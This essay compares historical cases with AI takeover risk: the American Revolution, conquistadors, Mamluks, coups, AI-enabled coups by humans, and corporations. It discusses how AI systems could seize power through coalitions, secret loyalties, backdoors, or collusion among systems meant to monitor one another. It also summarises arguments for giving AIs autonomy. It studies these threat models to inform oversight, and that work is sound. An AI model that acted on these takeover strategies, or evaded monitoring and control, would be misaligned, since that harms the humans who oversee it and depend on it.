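Several people foresaw the break, or something like it, a generation ahead. The clearest forecast appears in the published travels of Peter Kalm, a botanist from the Swedish kingdom who visited New York in 1748. He reported that Englishmen, including some born in Europe, had told him the colonies could form an independent state within thirty or fifty years. Kalm explained that they had not yet done so because their coast was unguarded and the French held territory inland. He thought this gave the British government good reason to value the French in Canada as a way to keep its colonies obedient. The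 Declaration of Independence came 28 years after Kalm's visit and 13 years after the French lost Canada.

In 1750 the French economist Turgot, then 23, told an audience at the Sorbonne that colonies are like fruits, which cling to the tree only until they ripen. He said America would one day do what Carthage had done. He gave no date and no mechanism beyond self-sufficiency, and his speech seems not to have been printed until after his death in 1781. Kalm's forecast, which appeared in print before the quarrel began, is better evidence that an observer could see the danger in time.

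In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind*, written in 1751, Benjamin Franklin estimated that over a million English people lived in North America, although barely 80,000 had crossed the sea. Land was cheap, so people married young and had many children. Franklin predicted that even if their number doubled only every 25 years, America would have more English people than England within a century. He was right, as censuses in the middle of the nineteenth century counted 23 million people in the United States and 18 million in England and Wales.

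But Franklin's political conclusion was the opposite of Turgot's. He thought that all these people would add enormously to the power of the British Empire. In 1760, pamphleteers were debating whether Britain should keep Canada at the peace. One argued for leaving it to France, since a neighbour who keeps us in some awe "is not always the worst of neighbours". Franklin replied that the colonies were too jealous of one another to unite even against the French, and that a union against Britain was impossible without "the most grievous tyranny and oppression". Ministers who read his pamphlet had reason to take the main claim seriously, since few people knew the colonies better.

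Franklin's mistake shows that it was much harder to predict how the colonists would use their growing strength than to predict the growth itself. Much the same may be true of AI. Researchers can extrapolate improvements in capabilities with some success, but they can't infer from the trend what more capable systems will pursue. And we remember Kalm and Turgot partly because events proved them right.

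Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, published in March 1776, is often cited alongside them, but it contains a different forecast. Smith thought Britain's American empire had cost a great deal and brought no profit, and he called it only "the project of an empire". He proposed giving the colonists seats in Parliament in proportion to the taxes they paid. American wealth was growing so fast, he wrote, that if this union held, American taxes might exceed British ones in little more than a century, and the seat of the empire would then naturally move across the Atlantic. The American economy did overtake Britain's about a century later.

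Smith's proposal is relevant to Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems be allowed to take part in democratic institutions so that they have less reason to fight. *Consider Granting AIs Freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that legal freedoms would give AI systems less reason to deceive people. Smith's proposal might well have prevented the war, but he thought it would also have ended with Britain governed from America, peacefully and by the rules. Software can multiply much faster than colonists, so any scheme that gave AI systems influence in proportion to their numbers or output could put them in control within years. People would then have to decide whether to count a lawful transfer of control as a success or just a slower loss of control.

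Smith also considered letting the colonies go. He thought a friendly separation would leave Britain with a good trade treaty and loyal allies. He didn't expect anyone to try it, because no nation had ever voluntarily given up a province, however troublesome or unprofitable. Rulers took pride in provinces, and governing them provided many well-paid posts.

### The colonies that stayed

Britain had 26 colonies in the Americas in 1776, and only thirteen rebelled. The loyal colonies held only around a fifth of the people, but they still allow a comparison that most historical analogies lack. They had the same ruler as the rebels in the same years, and many of the same laws, yet did not revolt.

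The historian Andrew O'Shaughnessy examines the Caribbean islands in *An Empire Divided* (2000). Their white planters shared much of the mainland's political outlook, and crowds on St Kitts and Nevis rioted against the Stamp Act. In December 1774 the assembly of Jamaica sent the king a petition that defended the American position on taxation. In the same petition, the assembly assured him that Jamaica could not think of resisting, since it had few white inhabitants and more than 200,000 slaves.

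O'Shaughnessy attributes the islands' loyalty mainly to their dependence on Britain for military protection and a sugar market. Enslaved people greatly outnumbered the planters and had risen in a major revolt in Jamaica in 1760, so the planters wanted British troops nearby and were willing to contribute to their upkeep. The islands were also exposed to the French navy. They sold their sugar in Britain, where high duties kept out cheaper sugar from French colonies. Many of the richest planters also lived in England, and they had an effective lobby in London.

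Nova Scotia is a harder test, because over half of its settlers had come from New England. In *The Neutral Yankees of Nova Scotia* (1937), the historian John Bartlet Brebner describes small, scattered coastal settlements with poor roads between them, all of which the navy could reach by sea from its base at Halifax. In 1775 settlers at Yarmouth, nearly all of them born in New England, asked the governor to let them stay out of the fighting. Most people in Nova Scotia wanted only to be left alone, though a small force attacked a British fort in 1776 and failed.

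In Quebec, most people were French Catholics whom Britain had conquered only recently. A 1774 act confirmed their right to practise their religion and restored French civil law. This helped keep the clergy and landowners loyal, and most people stayed neutral when an American army invaded in 1775. The act also angered the thirteen colonies, whose Declaration of Independence listed it among the king's offences.

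The comparison gives some support to Kalm's reasoning. Colonies that still needed protection or a protected market stayed, and so did colonies that the navy could easily reach. The colonists' opinions seem to have mattered less, since Jamaica's assembly agreed with the rebels but remained loyal. However, the thirteen rebelling colonies differed from the others in many ways at once. They were populous, adjoined one another, and had well-established assemblies and some experience of working together. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of dependence from the effect of size.

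The obvious inference for AI is that developers should keep systems dependent on people, for example by keeping control of the power supply and the chip factories. The Caribbean evidence suggests that this is a real safeguard, but the planters' dependence, and so their obedience, came partly from their fear of the people they had enslaved. Rulers can also end such dependence unintentionally, as Britain did by winning a war that the colonists had wanted it to win. A company that automates its own data centres to save money could make a similar mistake.

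### Kinship, consent and the Atlantic

The Revolution is in some ways a strange choice as a warning about AI, because Britain, the creator in the analogy, survived it, and most people now think the colonies were in the right.

The two sides had a great deal in common. Hannan (2026), in *The War of Independence was won by Brits*, even counts the victors as British. The colonists spoke English, used English common law and argued from English precedents. An AI system might share far less with its makers. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), however, argues that developers are already teaching AI systems to value things like friendship, law, democracy and liberty, and that the systems will pass these values on to their successors.

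The American case suggests that shared values would help with some dangers and not others. The colonists rebelled partly because they had learned British principles so well. Englishmen had fought a civil war over whether a king could tax them without their representatives' consent. Parliament took this principle to require its own consent, while the colonists took it to require the consent of their own assemblies. Similarly, the agent whose makers wanted it to collect a coin learned to run to a certain spot instead. In both cases, two different lessons fitted everything that had happened so far. A system that has learned to value liberty may well apply the idea to itself. In *Claude's Declaration of Independence*, the linguistics blog Language Log playfully asked an Anthropic model to write its own declaration. Claude declared independence from its own bad habits, but this provides no evidence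 about what such a system would do if it had real power.

Shared values probably did more to limit what the rebels wanted. They had no wish to rule Britain or replace its people, only to govern themselves and go on trading. Others fared worse than Britain did. Some 60,000 loyalists left the country, slavery continued, and in the peace treaty of 1783 Britain handed its Native allies' lands to the United States without consulting them. Before the war Britain had tried, without much success, to keep settlers out of those lands. The colonists' respect for rights was genuine, but they did not extend it to many of the people their independence affected.

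The colonists also had a moral claim. The Declaration holds that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed", and the historian Bret Devereaux's essay on it, *Collections* (2026), stresses how radical this was when kings claimed to rule by divine right. The Declaration asserts rights for all people, not just British subjects. Anyone who uses the Revolution to illustrate an alignment failure therefore has to take George III's side, which few listeners will want to do.

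Whether an AI system could have such a claim depends on whether it has interests that matter morally, which nobody has settled. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the possibility seriously and describes a future in which people and AI systems share power to their mutual benefit. It excludes outcomes that leave people dead, destitute or without rights. But the strength of the colonists' claim did not affect Britain's ability to control them. Similarly, losing control of AI systems would be just as likely if they had no moral claim, though it would be harder to accept.

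Finally, independence did Britain little harm. By the late 1790s British merchants were selling more to the United States than they had ever sold to the colonies, and the empire kept growing elsewhere. The two countries fought again from 1812 to 1815, but Britain itself was never in danger of conquest. Three thousand miles of ocean and the world's strongest navy protected it, and the former colonists already had what they wanted on their own side of the Atlantic.

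The most important disanalogy is probably that AI systems run on machines inside human countries and need the same land and electricity that people use. Goldstein worries that data centres may stand in the middle of cities, and that without their own territory AI systems would have no natural border at which a war could stop. He suggests giving them one, such as Antarctica. If people lost control of AI, they could not withdraw across an ocean as Britain did. Their position might be closer to that of the Native nations, who had to live on the continent that the winners wanted.

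The colonists won because they had numbers, distance and French help, not because they were cleverer than the British. Without French troops and ships, they could hardly have forced the surrender at Yorktown in 1781. The case shows that a creator can lose control of a creation no more intelligent than itself, especially when a rival helps the creation. The AI counterpart, again an inference, would be a rival state that shelters or supports a system its makers are trying to shut down.

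### The founders' checks as a model for AI

Some writers also look to the American founding for remedies to the risks of AI. In their analogy, AI, or whoever commands it, is the government that citizens need to restrain. Kotter (2026), in a September column titled *What Can the Founding Fathers Teach Us About Governing Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends the founders' principles as a guide, emphasizing human rights and limited power.

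The classic statement of those principles is *Federalist* 51, one of a series of essays written to win support for the new US Constitution. James Madison argued in this 1788 essay that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard but thought experience had shown the need for others. He wanted to divide power among separate branches and give the people in each the legal means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Congress was likely to be the strongest branch, so the Constitution split it into two houses. It also divided power between the national government and the states.

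Madison's design is an attractive model for AI because it doesn't require anyone to be good. He described it as using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives". If nobody can be sure that an AI system has the right goals, perhaps several systems with different goals can watch one another, with none having enough power to act alone.

A senator has a motive to resist a president because he has his own career and position to protect. Two copies of one AI model have no such rivalry unless someone creates it, and even different models may have learned similar things from similar data. Developers can give a monitoring system the means to block another system's actions, but they have to instill the motive through training, which brings back the problem the design was supposed to avoid. Christiano's concern about AI systems that expect a takeover to succeed also applies here,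 since rivals can gain by joining forces.

The analogy fits better when the aim is to restrain people who control AI. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version* proposes assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant and designing institutions that would survive it. It accepts that the United States must automate its military and executive branch to keep up with China, but warns that unless the checks on them are also strengthened, leaders could gain so much power that Americans "may never be free again".

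In *Federalist* 46, Madison answered people who feared that the new national government would use its army against the states. He calculated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, which would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. An automated army would not be limited by the number of people willing to serve in it, so his calculation would no longer hold.

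## Conquerors and armed servants who seized power

Hernán Cortés is a more useful precedent than the American Revolution for anyone who thinks an AI system could start with very little and end up in control. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and in August 1521 he took the capital of an empire of several million. The American colonies had millions of people and still needed French help to win their war. But Cortés came from outside, whereas people build AI systems and decide what to equip them with. Soldiers who took power from their own rulers are a closer match. Coups are also common enough to count, so they give some idea of how often such takeovers happen.

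### The argument from the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) brought the conquistadors into the debate. Kokotajlo, who worked at the research group AI Impacts at the time, was arguing against a view he had heard from several people he respected, which he described in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. According to this view, a dangerous AI system will probably first appear in one laboratory, with little money and few resources. To take over, it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require something like godlike intelligence or technology. Some people make the same point by citing China, which is far more capable than any one person but still cannot conquer the world.

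Kokotajlo thinks three campaigns of the early sixteenth century refute this. The figures below are his.

| Campaign | European force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final siege | An empire of several million, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the siege | Spain ruled central Mexico |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Spain ruled through puppets, then directly by 1572 |
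| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Richer states, some with more cannon than he had | Portugal held strategic ports |

Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. He defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. When he returned to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, the inhabitants had turned on his garrison, and he fought his way out at night with heavy losses. He came back the next year with a huge army of native allies. Pizarro arrived in Peru as a civil war was ending. He got a meeting with the emperor Atahualpa by promising peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage.

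Kokotajlo knew only these two stories when he began writing. He predicted that there were similar ones from the same time and region, and found Albuquerque after searching for about twenty minutes. This is part of his answer to the charge that he picked cases to suit his conclusion. A single great conqueror might be a genius or very lucky, but three from the same part of Europe within a generation need a common explanation.

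Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success partly to better ships, armour and weapons, though these did not make them invincible. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and sailed home, even though they would have known the country far better. He therefore also credits the conquistadors' strategic and diplomatic cunning. They could tell which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate, while local rulers misjudged them badly. He attributes this cunning to experience, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa.

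He concludes that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large region, despite little prior knowledge and constant infighting. An AI system might then need only better software for drones, military intelligence and propaganda to take over. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them and discover afterwards that the advisers were in charge, so the war would not have to be between humans and robots.

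In the talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A would-be ruler offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. He wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next fight. In the comments on the transcript, a reader asked why nobody has conquered the whole world if each victory makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that empires become harder to hold as distances and language barriers grow. That is a good answer for human empires, but it is less reassuring about software that can copy itself and send messages instantly.

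### What historians make of the conquest

The siege of Tenochtitlan was largely a war between Mesoamerican peoples. By Kokotajlo's own figures, roughly 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so they were about one percent of the attacking army. Historians broadly agree. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), puts the number of allies as high as 200,000. He thinks the Spaniards mattered as shock troops, who could use horses, guns and steel to open gaps in an enemy line for masses of allied warriors to exploit. The allies also fed the army, and porters carried the timbers of its thirteen ships across the mountains.

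The most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never subdued. Kokotajlo wrongly describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. Tlaxcala fought Cortés at first, then joined him in September 1519, before he had seen Tenochtitlan. Its leaders had their own war against the Aztecs and could reasonably have thought they were using him. Tlaxcala did benefit from the alliance, keeping a favoured status under Spanish rule.

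Cortés's small party became the centre of a coalition in a region already at war and stayed in charge when the coalition won, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered an empire. Kokotajlo accepts most of this and thinks it supports his argument, because it shows that a takeover doesn't require outnumbering anyone. But it also means that an AI system in Cortés's position would need many people who wanted to defeat others and saw the system as a way to do it.

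The evidence for the conquistadors' cunning is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from letters Cortés wrote to his king to justify an expedition he had no permission to make. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), the historian Matthew Restall doubts the letters' claim that Cortés took the emperor Montezuma captive soon after arriving and ruled through him for months. Restall thinks the Spaniards spent most of that time as Montezuma's guests and under his control.

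Kokotajlo later suggested Japan as a test of his idea about experience. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open, the Japanese government had read about the outside world for years and had advance warning from the Dutch. Its leaders kept well away from the visitors, and Japan stayed independent. Kokotajlo took this as mild support for his view but warned against relying on it. He was wrong to think Japan had avoided a change of regime. Domestic rivals overthrew the shogun's government in 1868, after concessions to foreigners had badly damaged its standing.

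On technology, the opposite objection is that the Spanish lead was too large to support a lesson about small leads. The military historian Bret Devereaux says Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. He thinks the decisive advantages were old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, many of which a Roman legion would have had. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cloth, and that the Spanish were nearly annihilated more than once. Both accounts can be true, because soldiers with a great advantage in open battle can still be killed in a hostile city.

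If Devereaux is right, the argument for a modest advantage depends mostly on Albuquerque, because his enemies had gunpowder too. But Devereaux also considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, and Albuquerque took only ports that ships could reach and supply. He also did not complete the plan by 1513, contrary to what Kokotajlo writes. That year he attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed.

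The longest dispute in the replies was about disease. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued that Old World epidemics had destroyed the American empires and that Spanish skill had little to do with it. Kokotajlo replied that the conquests would be nearly as alarming even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 percent. A force that had seemed able to take over a region 10,000 times its size could still take over one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society doesn't lose power in proportion to its dead. If nine people in ten die, commanders and officials die too, and few people are left who can organise a defence.

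The order of events partly supports each of them. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, but the Aztecs also drove him out before it did. The epidemic struck the city that autumn and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and Cortés took the city only afterwards. In Peru, the usual account is that an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), ranks disease and native disunity as the two main causes, with steel weapons third.

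Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", while noting that civil wars and unrest are common anyway. After reading several long histories, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct. The caveat seems better supported than its withdrawal. Albuquerque did win without a plague, but both conquests that brought down an empire depended on deep local divisions, and in both an epidemic had recently killed a ruler.

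Kokotajlo's defence of his choice of cases also leaves out some instructive failures. When asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. But Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Francisco de Montejo tried for years to conquer the Maya of Yucatán and had to withdraw, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept their independence for about three centuries.

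These peoples had no better weapons than the Aztecs, and European diseases reached them too. But they had no emperor to kidnap and no single capital to capture. In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards could take over existing systems of tribute and labour, and for years they governed through local nobles. If that explains the difference, a society that runs its essential services through a few central systems may be easier to seize.

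### Soldiers bought and trained for loyalty

Cortés owed the Aztecs nothing, and nobody in Mexico had chosen or trained him. The rulers of medieval Egypt, by contrast, carefully chose the soldiers who went on to seize power. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats this as an alignment failure, and its argument is serious despite the joking tone.

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, mostly Turks, and raised them as elite cavalry. They were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for something owned. A boy from the steppe had no family or tribe in the country to compete for his loyalty. He converted to Islam and trained for a decade or more, and his master then freed him and gave him an income from land. His children were freeborn and could not become Mamluks, and the land went back to the state when he died. The system was meant to give the ruler capable soldiers who could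 not build up hereditary power.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin, distrusted his relatives and relied heavily on this system. He bought about a thousand boys and housed them on an island in the Nile, which gave their regiment its name, the Bahriyya. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. The sultan died that November, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death while she and a few commanders ran the state. The Bahriyya played a leading part in defeating the French early in 1250. The sultan had been dead for months by then, although the essay describes him as still on his deathbed.

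His son Turanshah arrived from abroad to claim the throne. He gave posts to his own followers and threatened the senior Mamluks, who killed him on 2 May 1250. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with Aybak, a Mamluk officer. For a time they also kept a child from the old dynasty as nominal sultan. Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

*al-Mamluk Takeover* infers that initially loyal servants may not stay loyal, and that they don't need to be superintelligent to take over, as long as they do their jobs better than anyone else and can act together in a crisis. Once in power, the Mamluks controlled the purchase and training of new Mamluks, which the essay compares to the worry that AI systems could copy and improve themselves without human help.

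The first inference needs care, because there is little sign that the Bahriyya's loyalty to al-Salih weakened. Historians such as David Ayalon describe a Mamluk's loyalty as personal, owed to the master who had bought and freed him and to the comrades who had trained beside him. While al-Salih lived, loyalty to him and loyalty to his family required the same behaviour. The two conflicted only when a son whom the soldiers hardly knew inherited the throne and began to replace them. An AI system might similarly serve the people who trained it faithfully and still resist a new owner, a court or a government that took over the company. Its developers could not discover this by testing whether it obeyed them.

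The takeover was also less smooth than the essay suggests. In 1254 Aybak had the commander of the Bahriyya killed, and most of the regiment fled to Syria. Mamluk rule became secure only after 1260, under Baybars, who had helped kill Turanshah and took the throne after killing another sultan. The rule against inheritance also failed at the top, since descendants of the sultan Qalawun supplied most of the sultans for about a century. The soldiers kept power without being very united, which supports Kokotajlo's point about infighting.

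This had happened to earlier rulers. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and for most of the next decade soldiers installed and removed his successors. Rulers went on buying slave soldiers for centuries, presumably because ambitious relatives and tribal armies looked like the more immediate threat. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney found that before 1500 rulers in Western Europe came to stay in power considerably longer than those in the Islamic world. They think reliance on slave soldiers helps to explain the gap. Developers may likewise accept the risks of an AI system that is useful against a competitor, because the competitor looks like the more immediate threat.

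The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II did get rid of such a force when he destroyed the Janissaries in 1826. The corps began as the sultans' slave infantry and had deposed several sultans by then. Mahmud needed other troops to destroy it, so he first built up artillery units that would obey him, then turned their guns on the barracks.

The essay also half-seriously calls the takeover a civilizational upgrade, because the Mamluks stopped the Mongols, expelled the Crusaders and made Cairo one of the great cities of its age. Most Egyptians had exchanged one foreign military elite for another, and may have been better off. This is reassuring only if humanity corresponds to the Egyptian population rather than to the dynasty that bought the soldiers and lost power to them.

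### How often servants succeed

Individual cases like the sultans and Janissaries don't provide a base rate. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists and checked the doubtful entries against news reports. They count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite try, illegally and openly, to unseat the head of government. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

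Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and only twelve were in Europe. Attempts became less frequent after the mid-1960s but have not stopped. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported two coups and a foiled attempt in Africa within eight weeks, and Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to their online list in August 2026.

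About half of coup attempts succeed, but attempts are rare in any given year. A later version of the dataset has 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, over more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That gives an attempt in about 4 percent of country-years and a success in about 2 percent. A country that faced a 2 percent risk independently each year would have about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.98³⁵) of at least one successful coup within 35 years. The actual risk is very uneven. Bolivia had 23 attempts, while many countries had none.

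The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition and covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because news reports often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

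The list of attempts also reflects a selection effect, because officers who expect to lose usually stay in their barracks. The attempts that do occur are mostly ones that somebody thought worth the risk. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, often by seizing a radio station. Christiano similarly worries that AI systems would join a takeover once they expected it to work. Their good behaviour beforehand would be little evidence about the risk, as was the case with the East India Company's long deference to the Mughals.

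Slave revolts succeeded far less often. Herbert Aptheker, in *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943), counted about 250 in the territory of the United States, using a loose standard that included many plots. None ended slavery in even one colony or state. Spartacus's army held out against Rome for two years, and the Zanj rebels of southern Iraq fought the caliphs for fourteen, but both lost. Haiti is the one clear case in which enslaved people defeated their masters and founded a lasting state. The Haitian rebels greatly outnumbered the colonists, the French Revolution had divided their rulers, Britain and Spain intervened, and yellow fever destroyed much of the army that Napoleon sent to subdue them.

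The Mamluks had also been slaves, but their record of seizing power resembles that of soldiers. Plantation owners kept weapons away from the people they enslaved, restricted their movement and punished them for meeting, while the sultans gave the Mamluks horses, weapons, a shared barracks and command of the army. This suggests that what servants can do matters more than how much they resent their position, since people on plantations had far more reason to revolt than Mamluk officers did. The comparison is an unpleasant source of advice, because the methods that kept most revolts from succeeding were atrocities. For AI, the relevant choices are which powers to hand over and which systems may communicate with one another.

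### A proof that dictatorships must collapse

A parody about dictatorships tries to use this kind of history against people who worry about AI. It parodies a 2024 report by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, which argues that misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcome of training powerful AI without fundamental advances. The parody keeps the report's structure but replaces the AI system with a country and its developers with a dictator.

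It argues that a large, capable country contains many organisations that pursue outcomes effectively. They keep meeting new circumstances, so their abilities change in ways the dictator cannot foresee. Fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty because it doesn't cover many of the ways people can be disloyal, and the dictator cannot watch everyone. It concludes that rebellion is inevitable and that history should contain almost no dictatorships or absolute monarchies.

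History is full of conquerors and armed servants who seized power. One reader cited a count of about 55 authoritarian leaders in 2015, of whom 11 were at least 69 and on course to die of old age. The parody implies that if the reasoning gives a false answer about dictators, people should not trust it about AI.

Several readers thought the parody got a false answer because it changed the wording, calling rebellion inevitable where the original report had called catastrophe the default. One reader wrote that coups and revolts are common enough to make "default" nearly right. Others noted that a coup usually replaces one dictator with another, so dictatorship can last for centuries while individual dictators fall. This distinction doesn't help the parody much, because humanity is in the position of the individual dictator and would gain nothing from another ruler taking its place.

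Readers also disputed how similar the two cases are. A dictator's subjects are no cleverer than he is and struggle to organise, whereas advanced AI systems might be cleverer than people and better coordinated. One reply was that people could control how AI systems interact and could read their internal states and messages, which no dictator can do with his subjects. But people would need other AI systems to make sense of so much material. Another reader pointed out that many dictators survive partly by sharing power and wealth with the generals and officials they depend on, so their survival doesn't show that one party can fully control a more capable one.

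The parody does succeed against any argument that control will fail simply because it is imperfect. Dictators have survived for decades with very imperfect control. To get from imperfect control to a forecast about AI, someone has to use facts about AI to show why the failures would be larger or harder to reverse.

### People who might use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, uses the history of coups for a different purpose. *AI-enabled coups*, which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who use AI to take over a country. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he and his host assumed that developers had largely solved alignment and that AI systems did as they were told, in which case the danger comes from whoever gives the orders.

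Davidson describes three routes to power, each with precedents:

- In a military coup, plotters take over an existing army. He notes that more than 200 coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, which fits Powell and Thyne's count.
- In what he calls self-built hard power, a group creates its own forces with new technology and overthrows the government.
- In autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after some 40 years of fairly healthy democracy.

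Davidson acknowledges that most coups happened outside rich democracies, but he thinks AI could break this pattern by adding new vulnerabilities to armed forces, such as hidden backdoors in military software. His precedents for the second route are weaker. He cites the longbow, with which a small English army beat the French at Agincourt in 1415, but England lost the war and nearly all its French territory by 1453. He acknowledges that no one has built new weapons within a country and quickly overthrown its government with them.

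His main argument is about the people a coup needs. Even a dictator cannot collect taxes or hold every gun himself, so he depends on others who may refuse. In the Soviet attempt of 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. A plotter with an obedient automated army would face no such refusal. (Whether governments would also stop needing their citizens is a larger question, which the history of oil wealth bears on more directly.)

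Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and any of them might notice and report a colleague who tampered with it. If AI systems take over that research, one person at the top could direct all of it. That person could secretly use a small share of the company's computers to plan a takeover, and Davidson estimates that one percent might do the work of a million very capable people. The leader could also train models with secret loyalties, so that they seemed to serve the public while working for the leader. If those models then trained their successors, the loyalty could spread through the economy and the army. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a later interview, begins with how people stage coups without AI, a useful baseline for judging these claims.

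The danger of a person using AI to seize power may be hard to separate from the danger of disobedient AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power instead. The plotter has to trust the AI systems to carry out the plan and cannot easily use other people to check on them. Shajar al-Durr was in a similar position when her husband's soldiers put her on the throne in May 1250, and they had replaced her by the end of July.

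## Modern corporations measured against states

A modern corporation is in one way a closer match for an AI system than the Mamluks or the conquistadors, who wanted power for themselves. People set up a corporation to pursue a goal, and it can keep pursuing that goal even when nobody inside it particularly wants to. Some people cite corporations as proof that artificial agents already escape human control. Others reply that humanity has survived living with these agents for well over a century.

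### Firms as artificial agents

The comparison is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener grouped armies, government bureaus and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that neither these nor metal machines would give people the right answers unless people asked the right questions, and he recalled fairy tales about badly chosen wishes. Wiener's corporation is something like a genie that does what somebody asks of it, while later writers described corporations as having goals of their own.

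In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. He said a corporation may exist to sell beer or life insurance, but it must also bring in revenue, or it will go bankrupt or a larger firm will take it over. He compared its employees, including the chief executive, to the replaceable cells in a body.

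The same month, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described technology start-ups well, since they also aim to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He wrote that the people who run corporations, like most adults, can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

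A corporation can keep causing harm even if everyone involved dislikes the result. Suppose a paint company dumps solvent in a river, and treating the waste would cost $2 million a year. The plant manager would like to treat it, but her bonus depends on keeping costs down, and her predecessor lost his job for missing the target. The chief executive would like to treat it too, but he holds share options and answers to a board, which answers to shareholders. The shareholders include pension funds, and some of the pensioners live beside the river. If the company treats its waste anyway, a competitor that doesn't can undercut it and perhaps buy it.

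In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) largely blames pay for the failure of executives and directors to restrain their companies, because their share options reward them for the same thing the company is pursuing. He cites Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit their planned warnings to doctors. Purdue was eventually punished, but only after most of the damage had happened.

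Voting rules can produce a similar effect without payment. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors each think the company should open a plant only if it is legal, safe and profitable.

| | Legal? | Safe? | Profitable? | Open the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
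| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three oppose the plant. But if the board votes on the conditions one at a time and follows the results, it will open the plant.

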